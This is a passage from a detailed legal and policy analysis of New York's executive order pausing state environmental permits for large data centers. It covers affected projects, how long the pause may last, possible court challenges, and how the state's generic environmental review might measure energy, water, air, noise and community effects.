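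A related company, Cayuga Operating Company, does hold one DEC permit. On April 13, DEC allowed it to take up to 1,008,000 gallons a day from the lake until April 2031, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *TeraWulf Affiliate Approved to Draw 1 Million Gallons Per Day* (2026). The order pauses applications and does not cancel permits, so this permit remains in effect. But the permit covers system maintenance, sump pumping and dust control, not cooling a data center. Using the water for cooling would probably require DEC to change the permit, and the pause could cover a request for that change.

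TeraWulf may not need the lake for cooling. The local news site FingerLakes1 reports in *Lansing residents press TeraWulf on Cayuga Lake data center* (2026) that a revised plan from November has one building instead of four and a capacity of up to about 300 MW. The plan's closed cooling system would not routinely take water from the lake or release cooling water into it. Opponents had earlier objected to a plan to use up to 700,000 gallons of lake water on very hot days. If the new design works as the company describes, it might remove the need for a new withdrawal permit and perhaps a discharge permit.

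Other DEC approvals would be harder to avoid. The opponents' petition describes new power lines through wetlands. In July, TeraWulf was also considering generating power on the site, which could require an air permit if that involved burning fuel. The company hopes to submit new plans and technical studies in February 2027, and these should clarify which permits the project still needs.

The town may stop the project first. In November its board voted 3–2 to ban data centers and cryptocurrency mines, but landowners filed a protest that could raise the number of votes needed to four. *TeraWulf takes Lansing to court over records requests* (2026) describes a separate lawsuit in which the company accuses the town of withholding public records and breaking the open meetings law. Opponents have also sued over the zoning decision that classified the data center as "general processing". DEC's pause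 does not affect these disputes.

### The STAMP site in Genesee County

Stream Data Centers is proposing a much larger project at the Science and Technology Advanced Manufacturing Park (STAMP), a 1,250-acre industrial site in the town of Alabama, between Buffalo and Rochester. It would use 500 MW and cover 2.2 million square feet. When reporters asked whether the order would affect the project, a member of Hochul's staff said the state expected the order to affect projects that "still need" discretionary DEC permits, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026).

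None of the exemptions that the law firms describe fits Stream's project, although the headline of Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project*, published in December, suggests that it is exempt. Being in a manufacturing park does not make a commercial data center a manufacturing facility. Like any other developer, Stream could avoid the pause only if it needs no discretionary DEC permit or had a complete application before July 14.

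Parts of the design may reduce the number of permits the data center needs. According to the Sierra Club's *Update on STAMP Data Center* (2026), it would have a closed cooling system and 12 diesel backup generators, and trucks would at first take its sewage, about 20,000 gallons a day, to a treatment plant in Oakfield. If another plant treats the sewage, Stream may not need its own discharge permit. Having only 12 generators would also keep emissions down. But even at 3 MW each, they could supply only 36 MW of the site's 500 MW, and the Sierra Club says the tenants Stream hopes to attract generally require backup for all their power.

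The environmental review at STAMP also shows why Beveridge & Diamond's description is too broad. A memo for the Town of Alabama (2026) says that the county's economic development agency usually makes itself the lead agency for each project at STAMP, checks the project against its earlier SEQRA findings for the park, and gets advice from other agencies before deciding. The order does not require that agency to stop its review. Critics say the agency has a conflict of interest. Investigative Post's *Genesee IDA has conflict of interest in STAMP data center* (2026) reports that it could earn between $76 million and $126 million in fees if it approves the project. The agency dropped an earlier version of the project in 2025 after the Tonawanda Seneca Nation sued over the environmental review.

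Stream can still buy land because the purchase doesn't require a DEC permit. The day after the signing, Ashley (2026) reported in *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers* that the hydrogen company Plug Power said it would go ahead with selling land at STAMP to Stream for $142 million, with a final closing deadline in March. The sale is a sign that Stream is confident, but it doesn't mean the company has an exemption.

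### Other projects and DEC's guidance

The order also temporarily blocks a possible data center in Lysander, near Syracuse, according to Central Current's *New York paused AI data center development for a year*. The Cornell Daily Sun reported that around 20 large projects are on hold across the state. That is probably the number of proposals rather than applications waiting at DEC, since some developers may not have applied yet and others may not need a paused permit.

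DEC guidance could settle many questions about individual projects. Kosek and Lee expected guidance when they wrote on July 15, and Phillips Lytle said that without clarification from the state, developers would face uncertainty about how long the pause would last. The staff member's answer about STAMP does not go beyond the order's basic test. A developer with a renewal whose status under the order is unclear, or an application that became complete by default, would therefore benefit from getting DEC's position in writing before spending much money.

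### The business objection and the $10 billion figure

Business groups and construction unions objected that developers would not wait. Stacey Sikes, acting head of the Long Island Association, a business group, told Hughes and Chayes that investment and innovation would go elsewhere. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, accused Hochul of "taking her ball and going home" instead of setting rules for construction. Greenberg Traurig also warns that the order could drive investment to other states. According to Izaguirre (2026), Blakeman, Hochul's Republican opponent, wanted local governments to be free to make deals with technology companies when the expected economic benefit was large enough. Local governments can still make those deals under the order, but a deal is worth much less if the project cannot get its DEC permits.

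People who raise this objection often cite a figure. *New York Halts $10B Data Center Pipeline With Yearlong Ban*, an article in the commercial real estate newsletter CRE Daily, says the order stalled $10 billion in projects. But CRE Daily had already used that figure for the bill in June, in *New York Data Center Moratorium Threatens $10B Pipeline*. The bill has a lower threshold and different exemptions, so careful counts of the projects each would stop should produce different totals.

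The figure also looks too small to include STAMP. Orleans Hub puts Stream's proposal at $19 billion, nearly twice the supposed statewide total of $10 billion. If the order delays that project, the value of the proposals on hold is well above $10 billion. If it does not, the $10 billion must come from other projects, and someone would have to check which of those still need DEC permits. Either way, the figure measures proposed spending. Many of the developers would never have built, and others will build later, so it doesn't measure what New York has lost.

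Hochul replied at the signing that progress should not come with higher utility bills, depleted water supplies or noise, and that "we have no choice but to address these challenges." She promised to let projects proceed after the pause, in answer to the charge that she wants to keep data centers out. Nobody knows how many developers will still be interested by then.

In early signs of how developers are responding, TeraWulf has kept revising its plans for Lansing, and Plug Power said Stream's land purchase would go ahead. TeraWulf and Stream have good reasons to wait because they have already chosen sites that would be hard to replace. A developer that has not yet bought land can more easily choose Pennsylvania or Ohio, and New York officials may never know it considered the state. Izaguirre notes that New York had not been a destination for the largest data centers even before the order,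 which makes it harder to tell how many developers the pause has turned away.

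## How long the pause lasts and whether a court could end it

The order has no expiry date. According to DLA Piper and Hodgson Russ, DEC must hold applications until DPS submits both the final GEIS and the findings statement. The one-year figure comes from Hochul's press release, published by WebWire, which announced a pause of "up to one year". Other accounts omit the "up to". Carter Ledyard & Milburn calls the order "a one-year moratorium", and ABC11 headlined its story *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026).

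A press release does not bind DEC. If DPS has submitted nothing by July 14, 2027, DEC must keep holding applications even if Hochul signs no extension. Kosek and Lee point out that the bill's one-year term, by contrast, runs from a fixed effective date, so its pause would expire even if the state had finished no study.

### Does DPS have a deadline?

The law firms disagree on whether the order gives DPS a deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine says the order "sets no deadline for DPS to complete the GEIS". Foley & Lardner also finds no fixed deadline, and attributes the estimate of about a year to Hochul. Kosek and Lee write that the final impact statement "must be submitted within 12 months of this Order", but in their next paragraph they call the one-year figure "a target".

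Kosek and Lee can be right on both points, because a deadline for DPS would not set an end date for the pause. If DPS missed its deadline, someone might be able to sue it, but DEC would still have to hold the applications. Barclay Damon's *Effective Immediately* (2026) also describes the pause as lasting until there is a GEIS.

Davis Wright Tremaine and Foley & Lardner are probably right that DPS has no deadline. Both firms addressed the point directly. Kosek and Lee wrote the day after the signing, did not quote the clause they had in mind, and may have taken the 12 months from another part of the order. Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* lists a 12-month deadline for assessing whether the state's water rules are adequate for large data centers, but none for the GEIS.

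Two other deadlines do not apply to the GEIS. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a technical conference is due by the end of 2026 and a DPS white paper by February 12, 2027. An analysis on Mondaq shows that both belong to the PSC's proceeding on connecting large users to the grid, which was already taking comments in April, three months before Hochul signed the order. DPS could meet both deadlines and still be far from a final GEIS.

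The findings statement adds at least 10 days to the end of the pause, because SEQRA's regulations give the public and other agencies that long to consider a final impact statement before the lead agency adopts its findings. If DPS published the final GEIS on July 14, 2027, the pause would last until at least July 24. The PSC's commissioners will probably also have to vote on the findings at a meeting, since DPS is only the PSC's staff.

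### If the review ends early or Hochul changes the order

If DPS submitted both documents in April 2027, the pause would end then. DEC would resume processing applications but would not necessarily approve them, and it might have new environmental findings to consider. An early finish looks unlikely, though, because the PSC was still receiving comments on the draft scope in November 2026.

A late finish could be expensive for developers who have to commit money by set dates. Stream's final deadline to close its purchase of land at STAMP, for example, is in March, according to Ashley. Stream may therefore have to pay for the land before it knows when DEC will process any permit it still needs.

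Hochul could amend or revoke the executive order at any time by signing another one, without a vote in the Legislature. She could, for instance, add an end date or release projects already under construction. If she revoked the order, DEC could resume work at once, and the PSC could still finish the GEIS for its own proceeding. Foley & Lardner describes the pause as a "placeholder" while Hochul and the Legislature negotiate.

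### The fracking pause

New York has made permits wait for a generic environmental review before, and that review took almost seven years. It covered high-volume hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which pumps more than a million gallons of water, sand and chemicals into a well to crack the rock and release gas. DEC had published a GEIS on drilling in 1992, when a typical fracturing job used 20,000 to 80,000 gallons.

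The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit told most of the history in *Beardslee v. Inflection Energy, LLC* (2014), and Colligan Law's *NO STANDING TO SUE* (2014) fills in the later delays:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 23, 2008 | Governor David Paterson tells DEC to update its 1992 study |
| September 30, 2009 | DEC publishes a draft |
| December 13, 2010 | Paterson signs Executive Order No. 41, which requires more study |
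| January 2011 | The new governor, Andrew Cuomo, extends Paterson's order |
| September 7, 2011 | DEC publishes a revised draft |
| September 2012 | DEC asks the state Health Department to assess the health effects |
| February 2013 | The Health Department asks for more time |
| December 2014 | Cuomo's administration announces that it will ban the practice |
| May 13, 2015 | DEC publishes the final impact statement |
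| June 29, 2015 | DEC issues its findings statement, which makes the ban official |

Paterson's order gave DEC a timetable for revising the draft but barred permits until DEC completed the final statement. In September 2011 DEC said it would also have to issue its findings before granting permits. Hochul's order uses the same two documents to mark the end of its pause. The politics were similar too, since Paterson had just vetoed the Legislature's moratorium bill, which also covered conventional wells.

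The fracking review took so long partly because it kept growing. The health assessment, which DEC requested four years after the review began, added more than two years. The data center review could grow too. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, announced in readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026) that it and 23 other groups had called the draft scope too narrow. They want DPS to define roles for DEC and the Health Department and to study a future with no new or expanded data centers. These may well be good ideas, but each would take time.

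The fracking pause is a worse guide to how this one will end. DEC conducted the fracking review and issued the drilling permits, so it could use its findings to ban the practice. DPS and the PSC do not issue DEC's permits, and their findings alone could not make DEC refuse every data center. Hochul has also promised to let projects proceed under new standards. New York already has more than 130 data centers, according to Foley & Lardner, so DPS can study how they affect their surroundings, whereas DEC had to predict the effects of high-volume fracking in New York.

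Paterson also had a firmer legal basis for holding up permits. The 1992 study did not cover the new method, and SEQRA's regulations required DEC to prepare either a supplement to that study or a separate statement for each site before allowing the method. His order could therefore present the bar on permits as something SEQRA already required. But SEQRA doesn't require a statewide study before DEC rules on a single data center. A town or DEC can review each project individually, as they did before July 14, so the wait comes from Hochul's order, not from SEQRA.

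### Who paid for the fracking delay

A landowners' coalition with 70,000 members and the trustee of Norse Energy, a bankrupt driller, filed separate lawsuits to make the state finish the fracking review. The trustee blamed the bankruptcy on the state's failure to finish its standards, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Wallach v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation* (2014).

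A state trial judge dismissed both suits on July 11, 2014, without deciding whether the delay was lawful. Babst Calland's *New York Court Dismisses Suits Seeking to Compel State’s Environmental Impact Statement* explains that anyone who sues under SEQRA must show an environmental injury, and these plaintiffs had only lost money. According to the National Law Review, the judge acknowledged that this rule might leave nobody able to challenge the state's inaction, but he considered himself bound by earlier cases.

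According to the National Law Review, drillers with pending permit applications would probably have had standing if they had sued under the drilling statute for late processing, and courts have found unreasonable delays in other SEQRA reviews improper. A data center developer should therefore base its case on DEC's failure to decide the developer's application rather than on DPS's slow progress with the GEIS. Landowners and equipment suppliers who merely hope to profit from a project would find it much harder to establish standing.

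Companies that had leased land for drilling also lost a case against the landowners. Their leases in Tioga County ran for five years, and longer only if the companies were producing oil or gas. The companies argued that the state's pause extended the leases under a *force majeure* clause, which covers delays outside a company's control. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held that the clause did not change how long the leases lasted, according to Justia's *Beardslee v. Inflection Energy, LLC* (2015). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit then ruled for the landowners.

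That decision depended on the wording of those leases, but data center developers could face a similar problem. If a developer has an option to buy a farm by June 2027, a clause that excuses it from construction deadlines while the state withholds permits may not extend the option. Kosek and Lee advise owners and contractors to check their clauses on delay, damages and *force majeure* before a dispute begins.

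### Has anyone sued over the order?

Nobody appears to have challenged the order in court by early December 2026. Thompson Hine thought legal challenges were likely but knew of none when it wrote. Other lawsuits concern particular data centers. Native News Online reported that the Tonawanda Seneca Nation and the Sierra Club challenged the environmental review behind $472 million in subsidies for Stream's project at STAMP. A ruling in that case would not decide whether Hochul's order is valid.

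Challenges to a New York agency's action are usually brought under Article 78 of the state's civil practice law, normally within four months. The state could argue that the time to challenge the order itself ran out in mid-November. A developer whose application DEC later refuses to process would have a good argument that its own four months start with that refusal.

Developers also have practical reasons not to sue. A lawsuit could take longer than the pause, and the developer would still need a permit from DEC afterward. Hochul might also still sign the bill. The Legislature would then have approved a pause, so arguments about the governor's power would matter much less for the projects the bill covers.

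Environmental groups could also sue once DPS finishes. They can often show the environmental injury that SEQRA requires, and comments on the draft scope already outline a case that the study is too narrow. New York City has raised similar concerns. If a court threw out the GEIS, it would have to decide whether the pause resumed. The order ends the pause when the documents are submitted, which suggests the pause would not resume, but a group could argue that submitting an unlawful GEIS doesn't meet that condition.

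### The governor's power over DEC

Davis Wright Tremaine lists the governor's authority among the order's unsettled legal questions. The Legislature gave DEC the power to decide permits. The governor supervises DEC and appoints its commissioner, but cannot make law. A developer would therefore argue that Hochul changed the law for a whole class of applications by telling DEC to leave them undecided. Hochul's lawyers would argue that the order only tells an agency how to manage its work while the state studies a new problem.

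The Court of Appeals has ruled both ways on this question. In *Rapp v. Carey* (1978), it struck down an order by Governor Hugh Carey that made many state employees disclose their finances and limited their political activities, because Carey had gone beyond what the Legislature had enacted. In *Clark v. Cuomo* (1985), it upheld Governor Mario Cuomo's order to offer voter registration at state offices, because the order carried out the Legislature's existing policy of encouraging registration.

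Hochul can argue that her order carries out the policy in SEQRA, and that should be enough to support her instruction to prepare the GEIS. SEQRA gives less support to the pause, since it lets agencies decide on one project at a time. The bill also helps her little, because although it shows that the Legislature wanted a pause, it has no legal force until it becomes law. A developer could also argue that lawmakers passed it because they thought a pause needed a statute.

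Foley & Lardner reports that lawyers have compared the order to Hochul's handling of congestion pricing, the toll on driving into the busiest part of Manhattan. She halted the toll in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start, although the Legislature had authorized it. Opponents sued, and a state judge refused to dismiss their cases. But the toll began in January 2025, at a lower price, before any court had issued a final ruling on whether she had the power to stop it.

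### Conflict with the permit deadlines

The order is most vulnerable where it conflicts with DEC's statutory deadlines. Suppose a developer applies for a wetlands permit for an 80 MW data center and submits everything DEC's regulations require, including a finished town review. The order directs DEC to leave the application undecided, but the statute eventually lets the developer claim the permit by default if DEC never responds.

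A statute outranks an executive order. New York's Executive Law lets a governor suspend statutes during a declared disaster emergency, but none of the firms says this order declares one. The developer would therefore argue that DEC must follow the statute, and that the order can pause only decisions that have no statutory deadline.

The developer has the better argument. The state's best reply is probably that the GEIS triggers the rule suspending DEC's decision deadline while another agency, here DPS, finishes a SEQRA review. But that rule concerns a review that SEQRA requires for the application in front of DEC, and in this example the town has already completed one.

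A developer who won this case might still not get its data center built. A court would more likely order DEC to decide on the permit than to issue it, and DEC could refuse the permit if it had reasons under the wetlands law. Many developers couldn't bring this case because their local reviews are unfinished, so their applications would be incomplete even if the order didn't exist.

### Rules without rulemaking

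New York's State Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and take public comments before adopting it. A developer could argue that "no permits for data centers of 50 MW or more" is a rule because it applies to everyone, regardless of a project's merits. But the act's definition of an agency excludes the governor, so the order itself did not need to go through that process.

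Because DEC is an agency, its guidance on the order would be easier to challenge. The Court of Appeals held in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Albany v. New York State Department of Health* (1985) that a fixed, general principle is a rule if an agency applies it without regard to other relevant circumstances. If DEC announced that it would always count neighboring data centers together, whoever owned them, that policy could well be a rule. DEC would answer that it was only interpreting the order, and the act exempts interpretive statements that have no legal effect of their own. The developer's case would get stronger as the guidance moved further from the order's wording, a risk Kosek and Lee warn about with renewals.

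### Developers who have already spent money

A developer with a vested right can finish a project under the old rules after the law changes. In *Ellington Construction Corp. v. Zoning Board of Appeals* (1990), New York's Court of Appeals said this right requires substantial construction and spending under a lawfully issued permit. Money spent on land, design and lawyers before getting the permit usually does not count.

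Most developers affected by the order would fail this test because they are still waiting for the permit. Those that already hold every DEC permit they need don't have to rely on vested rights, since the order doesn't affect existing permits. The hard case is a half-built data center with a valid building permit but no air permit for its generators. Its owner may have a vested right against a new zoning law, but that right does not replace the missing state permit. The bill's exemption for projects already under construction would protect some of these owners, but the order has no such exemption.

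Developers in New York might argue as a land company did in North Carolina when it sued Chatham County over a 12-month moratorium that blocked its planned 750 MW project. The company claimed vested rights and an $11 million investment, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). The court will decide that case under North Carolina law. In New York, the $11 million would matter much less than which permits the company held when it spent the money.

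New York courts make an exception when officials deliberately stall an application until the law changes. In *Pokoik v. Silsdorf* (1976), the Court of Appeals ordered a village to issue a building permit after its officials had stalled a homeowner's application in this way. A developer would need evidence that DEC deliberately stalled its application before July 14, and ordinary slowness probably wouldn't be enough. Another obstacle is that DEC's permits are discretionary, whereas the homeowner was entitled to his under the old rules.

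A developer could also claim that the pause violates the U.S. Constitution by taking its property without compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), which concerned building moratoriums that had lasted 32 months, the Supreme Court held that a temporary moratorium is not automatically a taking. But it also suggested that courts should be especially skeptical of a moratorium longer than a year. The claim would therefore be stronger after July 14, 2027 than it is now, but it would still be difficult, particularly if the owner could use the land for something else.

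### Different treatment of similar projects

The order can treat two identical data centers differently. If DEC determined one application complete on July 13 and would have finished checking the other on July 15, it can approve the first but must hold the second. The owner of the second could argue that this denies them equal protection.

That claim would almost certainly fail. When the state regulates economic activity, it needs only a rational reason for treating people differently, and a new policy has to start on some date. Sparing the applications that DEC had already checked is a reasonable way to limit disruption. The 50 MW threshold is easy to defend for similar reasons, even though a 49 MW data center affects the grid about as much as a 50 MW one.

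A developer would have a better case if DEC applied the order inconsistently. For example, DEC might exempt one university's shared data center because the university uses most of the floor space, then refuse to exempt another university's because commercial tenants use most of the electricity. In *Charles A. Field Delivery Service* (1985), the Court of Appeals held that an agency must follow its own earlier decisions on essentially the same facts or explain why it is departing from them. DEC could use either measure, but it would need to explain why it switched.

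## How the state is to measure environmental effects

The order names five subjects for the GEIS: energy demand, water use and quality, air quality, noise, and disproportionate effects on disadvantaged communities. *New York reviews AI data centers as report warns of a rush* (FingerLakes1, 2026) gives much the same list for the draft scope. Published accounts of the order mention no numerical limit for any of these effects, so DPS has to choose the units, baselines and thresholds itself, and those choices can determine whether a data center appears harmful on each subject.

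### The five subjects

DPS can measure energy demand in megawatts, to see whether the grid can meet demand on the hottest afternoon of the year, or in megawatt-hours, to see how much electricity data centers use in a year. It also has to decide which total to count and what to compare it with. *Control data center buildout before it controls us*, by Tompkins County legislator Irene Weiser, puts the more than 12 GW that data centers are seeking at roughly 70 percent of the state's demand on an average day. The same 12 GW is 39 percent of the 2025 peak of about 31 GW. If DPS counted only 2,880 MW, the most that NYISO expects by 2040, the figure would be about 9 percent of that peak.

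The choice of year also affects the result. NYISO expects the state to be about 225 MW short of power in 2033 and 1,850 MW short by 2036 (Walton, 2026, *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*). A 250 MW data center would more than double the 2033 shortage but add only about 14 percent to the 2036 shortage. If NYISO's forecast already includes that data center, adding it would count it twice.

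For water, the usual unit is gallons a day, but DPS could count all the water a data center withdraws or only the part it consumes, mostly by evaporation. A data center that runs lake water past its equipment and then returns it withdraws a lot and consumes very little. But the water goes back warmer, so DPS would have to measure the effect on the lake in degrees. Water quality also covers the concentration, in milligrams per liter, of the chemicals that operators add to prevent scale and bacteria.

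A yearly average can hide the worst days. Suppose a data center takes 700,000 gallons a day, the figure opponents cited for TeraWulf's earlier plan in Lansing, on 20 very hot days and nothing the rest of the year. Its average is about 38,000 gallons a day, which few towns would worry about. But the 20 days may well come during a dry summer, when a small lake or well has the least to spare. A closed cooling system avoids most of this use but often needs more electricity, so a strict threshold for water could make the energy results worse. (DEC must also write a separate report on its water rules.)

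Permits often limit air pollution in tons per year, while health standards limit its concentration in the air people breathe, in units such as micrograms per cubic meter. Ten tons from a short stack beside a school can do more harm than ten tons from a tall stack in open country. DPS also has to choose whether to count what equipment could emit or what it will probably emit. If a backup generator runs for 30 hours a year and a regulator assumes 500, a common convention, the emissions estimate will be almost 17 times too high. The estimate would be much more accurate in a year with a long power failure.

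A November Sierra Club report shows how much emissions estimates depend on such assumptions. According to *New York reviews AI data centers as report warns of a rush*, the group used permit filings and other project records to estimate emissions from 12 large projects around the country that plan their own gas plants. Together, they could emit about 13,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and nearly 6,400 tons of fine particles a year. The group also estimated that gas plants built to serve data centers directly could emit up to 510 million tons of carbon dioxide a year if developers build and run all of them as modeled. It acknowledges that the utility forecasts it used for grid-connected data centers can include speculative projects and duplicate requests, which also make NYISO's queue a poor forecast.

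For carbon dioxide, DPS must also decide which power plants to hold a data center responsible for. An efficient gas plant emits roughly 0.4 metric tons per MWh, so a site that draws 50 MW from one all year causes

438,000 MWh × 0.4 = about 175,000 metric tons.

Much of upstate New York's electricity comes from hydroelectric and nuclear plants, so a calculation based on the upstate average would give a far smaller number. But those plants already produce about as much as they can, so gas plants will probably supply most of the extra power for a new data center, at least until the state builds more of other power sources. The higher figure is therefore the better estimate of what the data center adds.

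To identify disadvantaged communities, DPS can start from an official map, which a state working group drew using 45 indicators of pollution, health, income and other conditions. The map designates about 35 percent of New York's census tracts as disadvantaged. DPS still has to choose how far from a site to count residents. Suppose 3,000 people live within a mile of a site, 900 of them in disadvantaged tracts, and 20,000 live within three miles, 10,000 of them in such tracts. The share in disadvantaged tracts is 30 percent within one mile, a little below what one would expect from the state as a whole, but 50 percent within three miles, which makes the effects look disproportionate. DPS must also decide whether to judge new pollution alone or together with a neighborhood's existing pollution from highways and factories.

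Noise has the clearest unit, the decibel, and perhaps the most sensitive baseline. Engineers usually use a version called dBA, which counts low and very high pitches for less because people hear them less well. The scale is logarithmic, so one cannot simply add two sounds. If a data center's fans produce 45 dBA at the nearest house and the daytime background is 50 dBA, the total is

10 × log₁₀(10^5.0 + 10^4.5) = about 51.2 dBA.

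Few people would notice that rise of 1.2 decibels. On a quiet night with a background of 35 dBA, the same fans bring the total to about 45.4 dBA, a rise of more than 10 decibels, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. DEC's noise policy suggests a closer look at increases of more than 6 decibels, so DPS would find a possible problem only if it measured at night. Under a fixed limit of 65 dBA, DPS would find no problem at any hour. Measurements in dBA also understate a low hum, which some neighbors of data centers complain about.

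### Case 26-E-0045

DPS is preparing the GEIS in Case 26-E-0045, which the PSC opened for another purpose. Hochul announced the Energize NY initiative on January 13, 2026, and the PSC opened the case on February 12, according to Barclay Damon's *New York Public Service Commission Commences Proceeding to Address Interconnection Reforms* (2026). In its opening order, the PSC said it was exploring changes to how large users connect to the grid, to reduce their effect on rates.

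The case and the pause cover different groups of facilities. The case concerns "large loads", which the PSC had not yet defined in February and which can include chip factories. DPS could therefore produce a total for all large users that, like the queue figures, gives little information about the data centers waiting for permits.

On September 17, the PSC issued a positive declaration, SEQRA's term for a finding that an action may do significant environmental harm. It issued the draft scope the same day, according to FingerLakes1's *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026). Several steps remain:

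| SEQRA step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Positive declaration | Done September 17 |
| Draft scope | Done September 17 |
| Comments on the draft scope | Closed November 4 |
| Final scope | Apparently not issued |
| Draft GEIS | Still to come |
| Comments on the draft GEIS, for at least 30 days | Still to come |
| Final GEIS | Still to come |
| Findings statement, at least 10 days after the final GEIS | Still to come |

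On December 4, Earthjustice's *AI Data Centers Must Bring Their Own NEW, RENEWABLE Energy* (2026) still criticized the draft scope and did not mention a final one.

The PSC at first gave the public until October 20 to comment. Four days before that deadline, Senator Liz Krueger, Assemblymember Anna Kelles and 54 other legislators asked for a total of 120 days and five public hearings, which they said would be closer to what the bill requires. Krueger suggested that average New Yorkers did not know they could comment, according to the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026).

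The PSC extended the deadline by about two weeks, to the day after the November election. At a rally on October 28, advocates objected to that date and again asked for hearings, according to readMedia's *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (2026). The 120 days would have run until mid-January, which would have given residents more time to work through a technical document but might have made developers wait about ten weeks longer for their permits.

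SEQRA's regulations let people raise an issue missing from the final scope if they explain why it matters and why nobody identified it during scoping, and the public can comment again on the draft GEIS. But DPS will have planned its research by then and would need a good reason to start a new study. The legislators' announcement also says that anything missing from the final scope "cannot be part of the GEIS investigation", which is too strong. Kelles was more accurate when she warned that omitted questions "may never receive the scrutiny they deserve."

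### The technical conference and the white paper

The PSC held the case's technical conference on October 28. The presenters assumed that fossil fuels would power data centers until sometime between 2035 and 2040, according to Earthjustice's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026). On November 16, Earthjustice filed a motion for a second conference on whether and how renewable energy could power data centers instead.

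Earthjustice has an obvious interest in that answer, but its request also matters for how DPS measures air quality. If DPS assumes that gas will supply the added power until 2040, each additional megawatt-hour brings more carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxides, and DPS would not consider requiring renewable power as a way to reduce them. If DPS assumes that developers will build enough wind, solar and batteries, it could underestimate emissions. Studying both cases would show how much the emissions estimate depends on the power supply. Earthjustice's December 4 statement does not mention a decision on its motion.

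The DPS white paper, due by February 12, 2027, probably has to come before the draft GEIS. The draft scope covers changes to the rules on connecting large users and dividing the costs, and DPS would have trouble studying the effects of those changes before its staff set them out, which they are likely to do in the white paper. If the white paper comes out in February, DPS would have about five months to publish a draft GEIS, take and answer comments, and finish within the year Hochul announced.

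### What the draft scope proposes

According to *New York data center review will examine utility costs*, the PSC proposes in its draft to study the construction and operation of large data centers as well as the changes to the connection and cost rules. DPS would report the effects of construction separately from those of operation. This division is sensible because trucks and earthmoving may disturb neighbors for two years, while cooling fans may disturb them for 20.

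The list of subjects is longer than the order's, adding floodplains, wildlife, farmland, historic resources, transportation, odor, lighting, public health and community character. DPS would also consider whether the proposed changes support the state's climate law, identify harm that cannot be avoided or reduced, and compare alternatives, including taking no action.

The draft gives much less detail about methods. Weiser calls it "a laundry list of topics" and says it doesn't specify what data DPS must collect, how to analyze them or what would make an effect significant. If so, DPS could measure noise by day or at night, and that choice would determine whether the fans in the earlier example count as a problem.

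### Does it study data centers or only their grid connections?

The PSC expressly included the environmental impacts of both construction and operation among the draft's subjects, so some critics are wrong to describe it as covering only the grid. Advocates at the October rally described it that way, and NRDC's *Protect New York from Data Center Threats*, a form letter for the public to send to the PSC, says the plan "does not include environmental impacts of construction and operation of data centers."

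FingerLakes1's *Who pays for AI?* (2026) reports a more careful argument from the 24 groups that commented on November 4. They say that by presenting grid reforms as the action under review, the PSC could limit how fully it studies effects unrelated to those reforms. Under SEQRA, an agency studies the effects of a proposed action, so the description of the action matters more than the list of topics. If the action is a new rule on grid connections, DPS could discuss noise only if the rule would change how many data centers developers build or where they build them.

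A study of connection rules would largely leave out a data center that burns gas in its own turbines and never connects to the grid, though it could pollute the air more than most others. The Sierra Club has asked regulators to study such plants. Hochul's plan to make large data centers supply their own power or pay a premium could also encourage developers to build such plants. In a joint report, Earthjustice and the Better Data Center Project expect gas to provide about 80 percent of the power from "bring your own power" projects over the next five years.

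New York City raised a related concern in milder terms. In comments that readMedia quotes, it asked the PSC to clarify "certain aspects" of the draft so that the GEIS covers the range of large users that may come to the state and their cumulative and indirect effects. Earthjustice says the city's comments are "to the same effect" as its own, but in the quoted passage the city did not say that the PSC left out construction or operation. It asked for enough information to take a "hard look" at the effects, the test courts use when someone challenges a SEQRA review.

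### What "no action" means

The 24 groups want a scenario without new or expanded data centers because, they say, the draft's "no action" alternative is one in which development continues without measures to reduce the harm. On December 4, Earthjustice repeated that the draft has no outcome in which developers don't build.

The two baselines would give opposite results. NYISO's 2025 forecast had large users adding up to 19,200 gigawatt-hours a year by 2035, according to Barclay Damon's *NYS Energy Planning Board Releases Draft Energy Plan Detailing Pathways to Decarbonization*. That is as much electricity as 44 facilities would use if each drew 50 MW all year. Suppose, for simplicity, that data centers account for all of it and new rules would cut it by a tenth:

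| Baseline | Effect of the new rules and the data centers built under them |
|---|---|
| Development continues under the old rules | 1,920 gigawatt-hours less |
| No new or expanded data centers | 17,280 gigawatt-hours more |

Both rows describe the same future. The PSC's choice of baseline is defensible if the proposed action is only a change in the rules, because SEQRA's regulations define "no action" as what would probably happen without the proposed action. Developers were building data centers before the PSC proposed any reforms and would presumably continue without them.

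But the PSC has also described its study as covering the construction and operation of data centers. If building them is part of the action, the natural comparison is a New York without new ones. The PSC would have trouble justifying to the groups a baseline that assumes the very construction and operation it says it is studying. Including the second baseline would not commit the state to a ban, and DPS will need most of the same figures to report the data centers' total effects.

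### Which parts are optional

According to Weiser, the draft first promises to address cumulative effects but later says only that DPS "may" identify and consider them. She says measurable milestones for reducing harm, and consequences for missing them, are also optional. She finds similar wording on drinking water, fire risks and projects built in phases.

Weiser's criticism has support in SEQRA's regulations, which call for a scope to identify the information an agency needs and how it will get any that is new. But Weiser is an advocate as well as a legislator, and an agency has some reason to write "may" before it knows what it will find. For example, it might not need a detailed study of drinking water for sites that use almost none. The PSC can still fix the problem by choosing its methods in the final scope.

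The 24 groups also say the draft does not specify which reforms the PSC will consider to protect ratepayers, so the public cannot judge them. NYSEIA, a solar industry association, told the PSC in the same case that New York lacks a clear method for assessing how large users affect the cost of supplying energy.

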